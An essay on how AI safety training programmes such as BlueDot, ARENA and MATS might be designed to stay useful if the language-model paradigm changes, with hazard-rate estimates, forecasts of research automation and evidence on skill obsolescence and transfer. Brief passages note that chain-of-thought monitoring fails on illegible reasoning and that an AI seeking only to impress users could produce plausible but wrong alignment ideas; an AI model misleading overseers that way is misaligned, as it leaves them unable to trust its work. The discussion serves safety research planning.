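# Designing AI safety training to survive a change of AI paradigm

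## How AI safety researchers are trained, and what a change of paradigm would do to that training

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue something their makers never intended. *AI safety technical research*, a guide for newcomers from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the technical work as a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing systems, while theoretical researchers reason, often mathematically, about systems that nobody has built yet. There are more jobs at the empirical end, where researchers mostly study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

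Many people enter the field through training programmes that developed outside the universities. Their instructors mostly teach what works on language models, which is sensible while language models dominate. If developers start to build AI in a quite different way, part of that teaching will lose its value, and how much depends on what the training consists of.

### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

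A newcomer often starts with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Participants need to know roughly how developers train a language model before they start. They read and write on their own, then meet online in groups of about eight for a discussion led by an expert. More than 10,000 people have taken BlueDot Impact's courses since 2022.

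People may next attend a technical bootcamp, where they learn to do the engineering. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs for four to five weeks in London and had about 30 places in its October and November 2026 run. After an optional week on neural networks, participants build a transformer (the network design underneath today's language models) and examine its insides. They spend another week on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and another on testing what models can and will do, then finish with a short project. Much of this work uses particular software, such as TransformerLens for looking inside language models and Inspect for testing them. Places are scarce. The previous run, in May and June, received 571 applications, and 26 people finished.

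The third stage is the mentored fellowship, of which the best known is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest, and MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A shorter programme followed, scheduled for ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December (MATS, *Autumn 2026*). Each fellow joins a stream, a small group working under one mentor or team, and does a research project within that mentor's agenda, a line of research with its own questions and methods. Fellows can then apply to stay on for another six to twelve months, and most do. According to MATS (2026), these extensions account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme.

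The training programmes build on one another, though not everyone takes all of them. MATS's ideal applicant knows as much about the field as someone who has finished a BlueDot course, and ARENA's alumni include MATS fellows. MATS, the last stage, reports 631 alumni. It says that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, so what these programmes teach soon becomes practice in the field.

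Most of the empirical streams work on present-day language models, some of them deliberately. Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, leads a Google DeepMind team that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. According to MATS, he picks research problems that people can make progress on with "today's models". The streams that don't focus on current models are mainly theoretical.

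### Depth, breadth and taste

In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues name three qualities that MATS's staff want fellows to gain. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field of safety research, with enough technical ability to do something new in it. Breadth is familiarity with the wider landscape of organisations and agendas, a "toolbox" of theorems and knowledge from different subfields, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is judgement about research: which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, and when to drop a line of work.

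Depth looks the most exposed to a change in how developers build AI. An earlier description by MATS put "project-specific skills" under this heading, and a new kind of system would make those skills obsolete. A fellow who had spent a year learning to trace computations through a transformer could still use the underlying mathematics and programming, but might no longer be able to use the speciality itself.

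Only part of a researcher's breadth would survive a change of paradigm. Proved theorems stay proved, but knowledge of who is working on what goes out of date even when the paradigm is stable. Taste is probably the safest of the three, but it is still at some risk because people acquire it through feedback on particular systems. Someone who can judge which experiments on a language model are cheap and informative could be badly wrong about the next kind of system. This ranking rests on the definitions alone, so it deserves only moderate confidence.

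Fellows in that winter's cohort rated their own improvement on a ten-point scale, reporting average gains of 1.93 points in breadth, 1.53 in depth and 1.35 in taste. The smallest gain was in taste, which would be a concern if taste is the quality most likely to outlast a change of paradigm. However, the gaps are small, and these are self-ratings from a single cohort of 63.

### What counts as a change of paradigm

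A paradigm here means the dominant way of building and using AI systems at a given time, including their architecture, how they are trained and how people deploy them. A paradigm change happens when another way of building AI replaces the dominant one and breaks assumptions that current safety methods rely on. A larger or more capable language model is not by itself a paradigm change.

Fellows in one of the streams at MATS, for example, study the monitoring of a model's chain of thought. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of trouble. The method depends on legible reasoning, so it would fail on a kind of AI that reasoned in strings of numbers no person could follow, even if it had worked well the year before.

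Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the word "paradigm" famous, meant more by a paradigm change than a change of technology. He argued that scientists on either side of a revolution differ so deeply in their concepts and standards of evidence that they cannot compare their theories on common terms. A change of technology need not have this effect. An engineer who moves from steam engines to diesel can say precisely what improved, and everything the engineer knew about steam is still true. This is mildly good news for training, because old knowledge may stop being useful but remains intelligible, and some of it may turn out to apply.

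### Horses, manure and cars

Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, made the case for worrying in 2018, after an AI safety workshop organised by the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Gauthier questioned the middle ground of safety research, which deals with systems more powerful and more widespread than those of the day but well short of superintelligence. Many of these researchers expected their solutions to carry over to the far more dangerous systems that might come later.

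One of Gauthier's examples was a set of grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, in which a simple program moves around a small board and must avoid some kind of unsafe behaviour. Leike's team granted that the worlds were highly abstract, but argued that an algorithm that misbehaves even there is unlikely to behave well in reality. They had chosen the tests with very powerful agents in mind. Gauthier agreed that safety methods need to be ready before dangerous systems are, but doubted that methods devised now would still apply to those systems.

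The illustration came from city transport. New York in the 1890s had over a hundred thousand working horses. Their manure blew about as dust when dry and ran into ground-floor homes when it rained, and the flies it attracted helped to spread typhoid. Whole trades grew up around the problem, including sweepers who cleared paths for pedestrians, carters who hauled dung to designated blocks, and factories that boiled carcasses down for glue. A planner of the time could see two options, fewer horses or better cleaning. Gauthier admits that better cleaning would have looked like the right choice, since having fewer horses would have held back the city's growth. Then electric trolleys and motor cars arrived, and the choice no longer mattered. Cars brought exhaust fumes and made drunk driving deadlier, and expertise in manure could not have prepared anyone for these new problems.

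AI, Gauthier argued, has horses of its own, and offered a list of assumptions that might fall:

- developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards;
- they train it by gradient descent, nudging a large set of numbers a little at a time towards better performance;
- they fix the form of the model in advance and fit its parameters to data;
- they treat the data as independent draws from a source that does not change;
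- they give the system a distinct task or objective to optimise;
- where they train by reward, they let the system act in discrete steps, from a fixed menu of actions whose effects they specified beforehand.

Gauthier's list even included probability as the framework for learning, an entry Gauthier labelled heresy. Gauthier predicted that most of the list would be obsolete within decades, but called this only an intuition.

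Eight years is too short to judge that, but so far the list has held up better than the grid worlds. BlueDot Impact still expects students to understand gradient descent, and ARENA still gives a week to reinforcement learning, but neither lists grid-world safety tests among its published topics. Researchers turned to language models even though most of Gauthier's assumptions still held. A line of work can apparently lose its testbed while its underlying assumptions still hold, so a programme that tracked only those assumptions would miss some of the danger.

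A change of paradigm can make research useless in two ways. The first is that the problem disappears, as manure removal did when cars replaced horses. Gauthier's candidate for such a problem in AI was reward specification, the task of expressing what people want as a reward that a system can learn from. It matters only while several of the assumptions about reward-trained systems hold. The second is that the problem remains but the old solution no longer works. Cars hurt pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but stop lights and airbags are nothing like the methods used to control a frightened horse. Gauthier's standard for present-day research is therefore that its question must still matter after the change, and its answer must work whether or not the assumption behind it still holds.

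How much weight can the horses bear? Not a great deal, I would say of any single story whose ending the teller already knows,

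## Estimating how soon the paradigm might change

To decide how much of a curriculum to protect against a paradigm change, course designers need a rough probability that the change will happen while their trainees are still working. Even a poor estimate is more useful than an anecdote because it is easier to dispute.

We can distinguish three futures. Developers may keep improving language models until they have very capable AI (continuation). They may keep the language model but change how it works (drift), for instance by letting it go on learning after release (continual learning) or reason in a form that people can't read. Or they may drop it for a different kind of system (replacement). Only replacement is clearly a change of paradigm, but drift can also ruin a safety method. For example, unreadable reasoning would ruin chain-of-thought monitoring.

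### Byrnes's case for a different paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a new paradigm to replace language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, will be "brain-like". He thinks language models will never reach that level, whatever developers add to them.

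Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with that same design, people went on to invent farming, science and rocket ships. So a learning algorithm with this power exists, it is probably fairly simple, and nobody knows how it works. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which gives them abilities quickly but limits them to roughly what people already know. His example of something beyond them is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

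The cortex shows that another route to general intelligence exists, but not that language models can't get there. Byrnes believes they can't, and openly declines to argue for it. On the podcast Doom Debates in early 2026, he dropped his earlier claim that language models would "plateau", pointing out that chess engines keep getting better at chess, and said he supposed the models' power would have surprised him. He still thought that they struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts how, in the autumn, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours. It also quotes Toby Ord as saying there is still "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. If language models do have a limit, it is further off than it seemed a year ago.

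Byrnes estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree, when asked directly, that the algorithms might change, but answer every other question as if they won't. He supports the figure with a list of organisations and an anecdote rather than a survey. In the anecdote, he opened the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and scrolled through 20 posts before finding one that didn't concern or assume language models. Even if the true share is well below 95%, very few people may be preparing for anything else.

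Byrnes also expects hardly any warning. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, developers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. If he is right, trainees who planned to switch when the new systems appeared would be too late to do much. A commenter on the post argued that the change will be more gradual, because developers will first have weak versions of the new method, will combine them with language models, and will need much more computing power than Byrnes supposes. People could then retrain as the change happened. For a training programme, the speed of the change matters about as much as its date, since it determines whether being able to switch later is useful.

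On the date itself, Byrnes offers "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody knows.

### Language models are still improving

Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that the current paradigm will continue for now. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki regards progress on this measure as the key to understanding advances in AI (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

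*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the current paradigm were nearing its limits, the decline should be slowing instead.

Several people doubt the acceleration. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the sudden drop may be the company catching up all at once. Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers unlikely but possible, because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och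 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of model capabilities show no matching break in trend. Estimating the chance of a replacement doesn't require resolving most of these doubts. It matters more that the loss is still falling, including at Anthropic, whose curve Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

The most useful part of OpenAI's record for a programme designer may be the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when, as Mowshowitz reads it, pretraining hardly improved. OpenAI kept building language models and made its progress in later stages of training, mainly by using reinforcement learning to make models reason at length. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So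 when one source of improvement stalled, the paradigm drifted rather than being replaced. This is only one case, but it should make people slower to predict the end of the paradigm whenever a curve flattens.

New designs also account for less of the progress than better data does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models, including changes of architecture, made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio may differ for the largest models.

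This evidence does little to weaken Byrnes's scenario. He expects the successor to look like a niche research topic until shortly before it takes over, and that could happen even while language models' loss keeps improving. The evidence is more relevant to demand for a successor, since developers have little reason to look for one while the current method keeps working. Regulation could change that. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and Lorica notes Anthropic's reply that developers held to such a limit might rely more on reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods.

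### An estimate from the age of past advances

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who think that human-level AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. It estimates how soon one might arrive without a theory of intelligence, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is sixteen years old, so an advance that large should take about sixteen more.

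Those are middle estimates, with an even chance on either side. Alexander also puts a 25% chance on the smaller advance arriving within three years and on the larger one within five. Both figures fit a standard formula. If the present paradigm has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

For the transformer, this gives 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. For deep learning, the estimate reaches 25% at 5.3 years, which is close to Alexander's five.

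A designer who compares options year by year will want an annual hazard, which is the chance of a change in a given year if none has happened yet. If the hazard is h in every year, the chance of getting through n years without a change is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that equal to 75% gives

h = 1 − 0.75^(1/n)

which comes to about 9% a year when n is three and about 6% when n is five.

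The two rates apply to different parts of a curriculum. An advance the size of the transformer would make knowledge of transformer internals obsolete, but not knowledge of gradient descent. Only an advance the size of deep learning would invalidate most of the assumptions on Gauthier's list. So the 9% rate fits transformer-specific tooling, and the 6% rate fits whatever depends on deep learning in general.

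A constant hazard is only an approximation. Under Lindy's law the hazard falls as the paradigm ages, because each further year of survival is evidence that it will last. For the transformer it starts at 10% in the first year and drops to about 5% by the tenth. The error is small over a few years and grows later:

| Years from now | Constant 9% | Lindy, transformer | Constant 6% | Lindy, deep learning |
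|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 17% | 16% |
| 5 | 38% | 36% | 27% | 24% |
| 10 | 61% | 53% | 46% | 38% |

The hazard probably doesn't follow either pattern. Alexander expects developers to ignore new paradigms while scaling works and then, if it stalls, to try the proposals they already have. On that view, the hazard is low now and would jump after a stall. Alexander also thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI's own contribution, will bring the next advance sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

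Developers also need time after a method is invented before they build everything with it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which developers have now done, so the next delay could be shorter, but it is unlikely to be zero. The whole estimate also depends on the age of a single technology and on one writer's choice of which advances count. Byrnes's view is a useful check because he is far surer than Alexander that a replacement is coming, yet he doubts that it will come in under five years. An even chance of a change by year 15, the middle of his range, corresponds to a constant hazard of about 4.5% a year.

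Drift is more frequent. Alexander lists two landmark advances since the transformer, both in language models: training on human feedback in 2022, which made chatbots possible, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Two in nine years is roughly a 20% chance each year. That rate is uncertain because it rests on only two events, and not every such advance makes a safety method useless, but a designer should expect at least one advance during an ordinary research career.

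### When AI does most of the safety research

Trainees' skills can also stop being useful because AI takes over the work, and this may happen before the paradigm changes.

*Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, written in early 2025, argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely. It therefore recommends that organisers favour people who could make a real contribution within two or three years, such as graduate students and skilled researchers. A commenter objected to the preference for graduate students, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates may look more promising over so short a period.

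The advice draws on a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and at the time gave 2025 and 2026 a combined probability of 38%. Those two years are now almost over, and MATS has just run its largest cohort. This doesn't refute the forecast, which put most of its probability on later years, but it shows the risk of planning a programme only for short timelines. The post itself advises groups to plan for succession, partly because timelines could be longer than expected.

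AI has taken over some of the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tracked how much of its research and development AI performs. Claude led about 26% of it in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI did. A separate Claude model then graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No kind of work was graded fully autonomous. "Led" is the next grade down, where AI does most of the work from high-level instructions and people supervise.

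That is a fast rise, but a model's judgement of its own share of the work is weak evidence, and the figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not just safety research. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company from August to October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI had a similar doubling in 2024,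 when AI agents weren't yet good enough to be the cause. Anthropic's doubling may instead be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, arriving later.

Forecasters looking at the same evidence reach estimates more than a decade apart. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, wrote on 13 November that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said at least most of a decade. Two weeks after the November forecast, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's middle estimate for full automation is 2040. The disagreement is over whether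 AI can keep improving AI with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it can.

These forecasts are about AI research or work in general, and safety research could take longer to automate. Byrnes points out that people have often been impressed by alignment ideas that turned out to be wrong, so an AI that cared only about impressing its users could produce plausible but wrong ideas. While that risk remains, someone has to be able to check the work. A new trainee might have about three useful years if Patel is right, or about fourteen if Erdil is. A MATS fellow who takes a twelve-month extension would spend about a third of Patel's three years still in the programme.

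The choice between those two horizons affects the estimate more than the choice between Alexander's two hazards. The chance of a replacement within three years is 17% at the lower hazard and 25% at the higher one. The chance within fourteen years is 58% at the lower hazard and 73% at the higher one.

### Would automated research bring a new paradigm sooner?

Automated AI research might speed up both AI progress and the change of paradigm. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as language models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear once AI has automated research. Patel supports the idea with an example from history. Many researchers had seen what attention, the transformer's central mechanism, could do before the transformer appeared in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Present AI is good at this kind of work, which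 takes enormous persistence in connecting existing ideas. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

A surge of that kind could still leave the language model in place. Automated researchers will work on whatever their employers reward, which for now is better data and better training for language models. They may also miss ideas that work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods bring little or no benefit in a small experiment but a large one in a full-sized training run, although he expects this to slow automated progress only slightly. Byrnes thinks people will find the next paradigm, with language models serving only as helpful research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. That comparison looks dated now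 that AI leads a quarter of the research at a major developer, but leading well-defined tasks is still some way from coming up with a replacement for the transformer.

If automation does double the hazard, from 9% to 18% a year, and leaves people only three years of useful work, the chance of a replacement in that time is 45%. But it would come partway through the three years, if at all, so on average only about nine months of a trainee's useful work would fall after it. If progress is slow, with a 6% hazard and fourteen useful years, the average is more than four and a half years. Preparing people for a new paradigm is therefore useful mainly if AI progress turns out slower than Patel expects, and combining Patel's hazard with Erdil's horizon would greatly overstate its value.

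### Three numbers to carry forward

A reasonable starting estimate is a 6% chance each year that the current paradigm will be replaced, if it hasn't been already. Alexander's 9% is better as a high estimate, because language models are still improving and a new method would need time to replace them after its invention. Someone convinced that developers won't abandon a method that is still yielding returns could try 3%.

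How long human work will remain useful is best treated as two separate cases, three years and fourteen years, each with its own hazard, because hardly any of these forecasters expects the average of eight or nine years.

The last number is the weight given to work done after the change, compared with the same amount of work before it. A weight of 1 counts both equally. Byrnes's reasoning supports a weight above 1, since he thinks the new systems will be the more dangerous kind and few people are preparing for them. It also supports a weight below 1, because if superintelligence follows within two years, or within weeks, newly retrained researchers will have little time to affect anything. If the commenter who expects a gradual merger is right, researchers will have more time, and the danger will look more familiar. No measurement will settle the right weight soon, so a designer should first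 check whether weights of 0.5 and 2 lead to different decisions before debating it.

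## Evidence on how long general and specialised skills keep their value

If the paradigm changes, fundamentals such as statistics, experimental design and learning theory will probably outlast tooling, meaning software and techniques that suit only one kind of AI system. This is nearly true by definition, because fundamentals don't depend on the kind of system. But knowledge can remain correct and still be of little use to the person who has it.

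Nothing has replaced language models since the fellowships began, so nobody has seen how safety researchers cope with a change of paradigm. The nearest evidence comes from economists who compare the careers of people with different kinds of education, and from psychologists who study transfer, which means applying what was learned in one setting to another.

### What job adverts and graduates' pay show

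*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) measures how fast American employers change the skills they ask for. It uses about 22.7 million online job adverts from 2007 and 2019, which the analytics firm Burning Glass Technologies gathered from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. The adverts mention 15,003 different skills, from problem-solving to JavaScript.

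Deming and Noray compared job adverts from 2007 and 2019 placed by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city. In 2019, 29% of adverts asked for at least one new skill, rising to 47% for computer and mathematical jobs. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent, or no more than a twentieth as common, in 2007. They counted it as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and by 2019 had disappeared or become no more than a fifth as common. Specific software accounted for about a third of the turnover, with Python and R among the new skills and Adobe Flash and Solaris among the old.

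Old skills disappeared more slowly than new ones arrived. About 16% of the 2007 adverts for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. People in these jobs had to keep learning new tools, but most of the skills employers asked for in 2007 were still in some demand.

Deming and Noray compared occupations by adding up how much the share of job adverts listing each skill changed between 2007 and 2019, counting rises and falls alike. If 20% of adverts for computer scientists listed Python in 2007 and 80% did in 2019, Python would add 0.6 to the score. The average score was 3.01. Computer occupations scored 4.80 and schoolteachers 1.64. About 41% of adverts for computer and engineering jobs listed a new skill, whether the job was for beginners or for people with twelve years' experience.

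Deming and Noray's model treats a career as a race between learning on the job and obsolescence. In year t, a worker earns

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the going wage in that career, H is what the worker learned in school, a is how much they learn each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose that w is 1, and someone starts with an H of 10 and learns 1 more each year. After ten years they earn 20 if nothing becomes obsolete, 16.3 if 2% of tasks change each year, and 12.0 if 5% do. Someone who learns twice as fast earns 30 with no obsolescence and 18.0 with 5%, so their lead over the slower learner shrinks from 10 to 6. The model therefore implies that pay rises more slowly in fast-changing careers and that fast learners have the most to gain by leaving them.

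The formula applies the same rate of depreciation to everything a worker knows, so it can't show whether a worker's knowledge of fundamentals outlasts their knowledge of tools. It only describes what should happen if skills lose value faster in some careers than in others.

Deming and Noray tested these predictions on the pay of graduates aged 23 to 50, using census survey data from 2009 to 2017. Computer science and engineering graduates started out earning about 0.45 log points more than graduates in the comparison subjects, and by age 50 the gap was about 0.33. That is a fall from 57% to 39%, according to *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM careers*, a plain-language summary of the paper published by Microeconomic Insights. The premium for business degrees fell from about 0.38 to 0.20 log points, while life, physical and social science graduates gained ground. Pay rose quickly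 in every group, but the technical graduates lost part of their lead, though most of the others had not caught up by age 50.

People often quote a steeper fall from an earlier working paper, Deming and Noray's *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), which reported that the premium for applied degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) drops by more than 50% in the first ten years of work. It found no such drop for "pure" subjects such as physics and mathematics. That version used job adverts only up to 2017, and only for jobs that required a degree. The published paper compares subjects by how fast the skills in their graduates' jobs change. With every subject included, graduates of a subject where skills change one standard deviation faster than average earn 30% more at age 24 and 20% more at age 50. Leaving out education degrees changes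 these figures to 52% and 16%. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, since American public schools pay teachers on fixed scales, but a robust result shouldn't change this much when 9% of the sample is removed.

A more serious problem with using this work to defend fundamentals is that the decline in the earnings premium is tied to the job rather than the degree. Graduates of other subjects who worked in computing or engineering began with a premium of nearly 40%, which fell to 20% within a decade. The premium grew for computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other jobs. Of all computer science and engineering graduates, 59% work in computer and engineering jobs at age 26 and 41% at age 50, and nearly all of those who leave move into management outside technical fields. So a specialised education kept its value for those who left the fast-changing jobs, although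 the people who leave may differ from those who stay.

Deming and Noray also looked at older newspaper adverts, and found that the skills in STEM jobs changed much faster during the computer revolution of the 1980s. In the same years, the pay of STEM workers aged 23 to 26, relative to that of their older colleagues, was 18% to 24% higher than in the mid-1970s. This gain shrank to 8% in the late 1990s as change slowed. These findings suggest that new people could be trained once a new paradigm arrives, instead of preparing today's trainees for it. That would work if the change took a decade, as it did with personal computers, but not if Byrnes is right that there will be two years at most.

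The paper also mentions the collapse in demand for Flash programmers after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. Horton and Tambe found that the programmers' wages didn't suffer, because they quickly learned other technical skills. Their specialised knowledge was no longer in demand, but something they had learned along with it, or their ability to learn, was still valuable. However, they could move to other web technologies that were already well documented. The first researchers to work on a new kind of AI would have much less existing material to learn from.

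### General and vocational education over a working life

The Flash programmers were adapting to the loss of one tool, but differences in education may matter more over a whole career. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) examines whether vocational education, which prepares people for a particular occupation, helps them at first and harms them later. Its main data come from a mid-1990s adult literacy survey, and it concentrates on men aged 16 to 65 in eleven countries with large vocational systems.

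Hanushek and colleagues looked at how the gap in employment rates between people with general and vocational education changes with age. A simple comparison of the rates would mix the effects of education with differences between the people who choose each type. Their approach works if the kinds of people who choose each type have stayed the same over the years, so that today's 55-year-olds are a fair guide to the future of today's 25-year-olds.

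At age 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational one. The gap closed by about 2.1 points every ten years, which gives

gap = −6.9 + 0.21 × (age − 16)

and puts the crossover at about age 49. Adding the men's literacy scores to the analysis moved it to 54. The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprenticeships are most common, and absent in countries with little vocational education.

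Hanushek and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises because apprentices do physical work and wear out sooner. In a German survey of 118,604 men, the pattern remained after they excluded occupations in which most workers often carry heavy loads, and then those in which most often stand. They also compared 3,417 Austrian men who had lost their jobs when a plant closed with similar men whose plants had stayed open. Blue-collar workers recovered better than white-collar workers before age 50, but worse after 50. A taste for early retirement is unlikely to explain this, because workers don't choose when a plant closes. But blue-collar work is only a rough stand-in for vocational education, and the absolute change in employment was the same for both groups over 50.

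This evidence has other limits. When Hanushek and colleagues counted only men who were working or looking for work, the result for the eleven countries was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual level. They consider this test too strict, because many older men who lose their jobs go straight into early retirement. The study also provides little evidence about women. Deming and Noray's working paper cites research by Malamud and Pop-Eleches that found almost no difference between general and vocational education for students who could have taken either. On that evidence, most of the visible gap reflects which students choose each type.

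Even if the reversal is real, it doesn't always make general education the better choice. Hanushek and colleagues estimated lifetime earnings in the three apprenticeship countries, discounting future income at 3% a year. General education led by 24% in Germany and 6% in Denmark, but vocational education led by 8% in Switzerland. They suggest that adaptability was worth less in Switzerland because its economy grew more slowly. The pattern fits their theory, but three countries are too few to test it.

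Hanushek and colleagues also found that men with a general education were somewhat more likely to have had job-related training in the past year (37% against 30%). Perhaps their schooling only made it easier to keep learning, and didn't directly help them cope with new technology. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. Psychologists have argued over the same distinction for decades.

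### Near and far transfer

The main objection to teaching fundamentals as a precaution is that people often fail to use general knowledge in new settings. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. The practice improved their estimates for rectangles but did little for their estimates of circles and triangles. In the 1980s, Gick and Holyoak had people read a story about how a general captured a fortress, then gave them a medical problem with an analogous solution. Many didn't make the connection. In 1993, the psychologist Douglas Detterman reviewed this kind of research and concluded that "transfer is rare" and depends directly on how similar the two situations are.

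Psychologists call it near transfer when people apply a skill in a similar situation, and far transfer when the new situation seems to have little in common with the old one. A mechanic who repairs a new model of a familiar engine relies on near transfer, while a chess player who uses chess strategy in business is attempting far transfer. If Detterman is right, a researcher who moves from one language model to the next will manage, but one who faces an entirely new kind of system may get little help from a statistics course.

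But "far" can mean several things. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that the dispute had lasted a century because people were comparing studies that differed in too many ways. They set out nine dimensions, three of which concern what someone transfers, such as whether it is a specific procedure or a general principle. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social situation and the format. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but thought it misguided to look for a single figure for far transfer. They also noted that many important combinations of these dimensions had not been tested.

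For a safety researcher, a change of paradigm would be far on some of these dimensions and near on others. The system would be different, and years might have passed since the training. But the researcher would probably still be running experiments for the same purpose, with similar colleagues, and would know that the old methods needed checking. Knowing this could help a good deal. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, observes that students often know the relevant concept but don't realise that it applies. Gick and Holyoak's subjects had no reason to connect a story about a fortress with medicine, whereas a researcher who meets a new kind of AI will be looking for anything that might help.

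### Measuring how fast people learn the next thing

Bransford and Schwartz (1999) argued in *Rethinking Transfer* that much of the pessimism about transfer came from how psychologists test for it. In the usual experiment, people face a new problem without books, colleagues or a chance to correct a first attempt. Bransford and Schwartz call this "sequestered problem solving", after the practice of isolating a jury. Employers expect new staff to learn what they don't already know, using the help available. Bransford and Schwartz therefore proposed measuring "preparation for future learning", which is how quickly and how well someone learns the next thing.

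The two measures can give opposite results. Bransford, Schwartz and two colleagues asked ten-year-olds and college students to plan the recovery of the bald eagle. Both groups' plans were very poor, so the usual test showed no benefit from the students' extra schooling. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the students asked about ecosystems, predators and the kinds of specialist they would need. This is suggestive, but the students were also much older, and nobody checked whether their better questions led to better plans.

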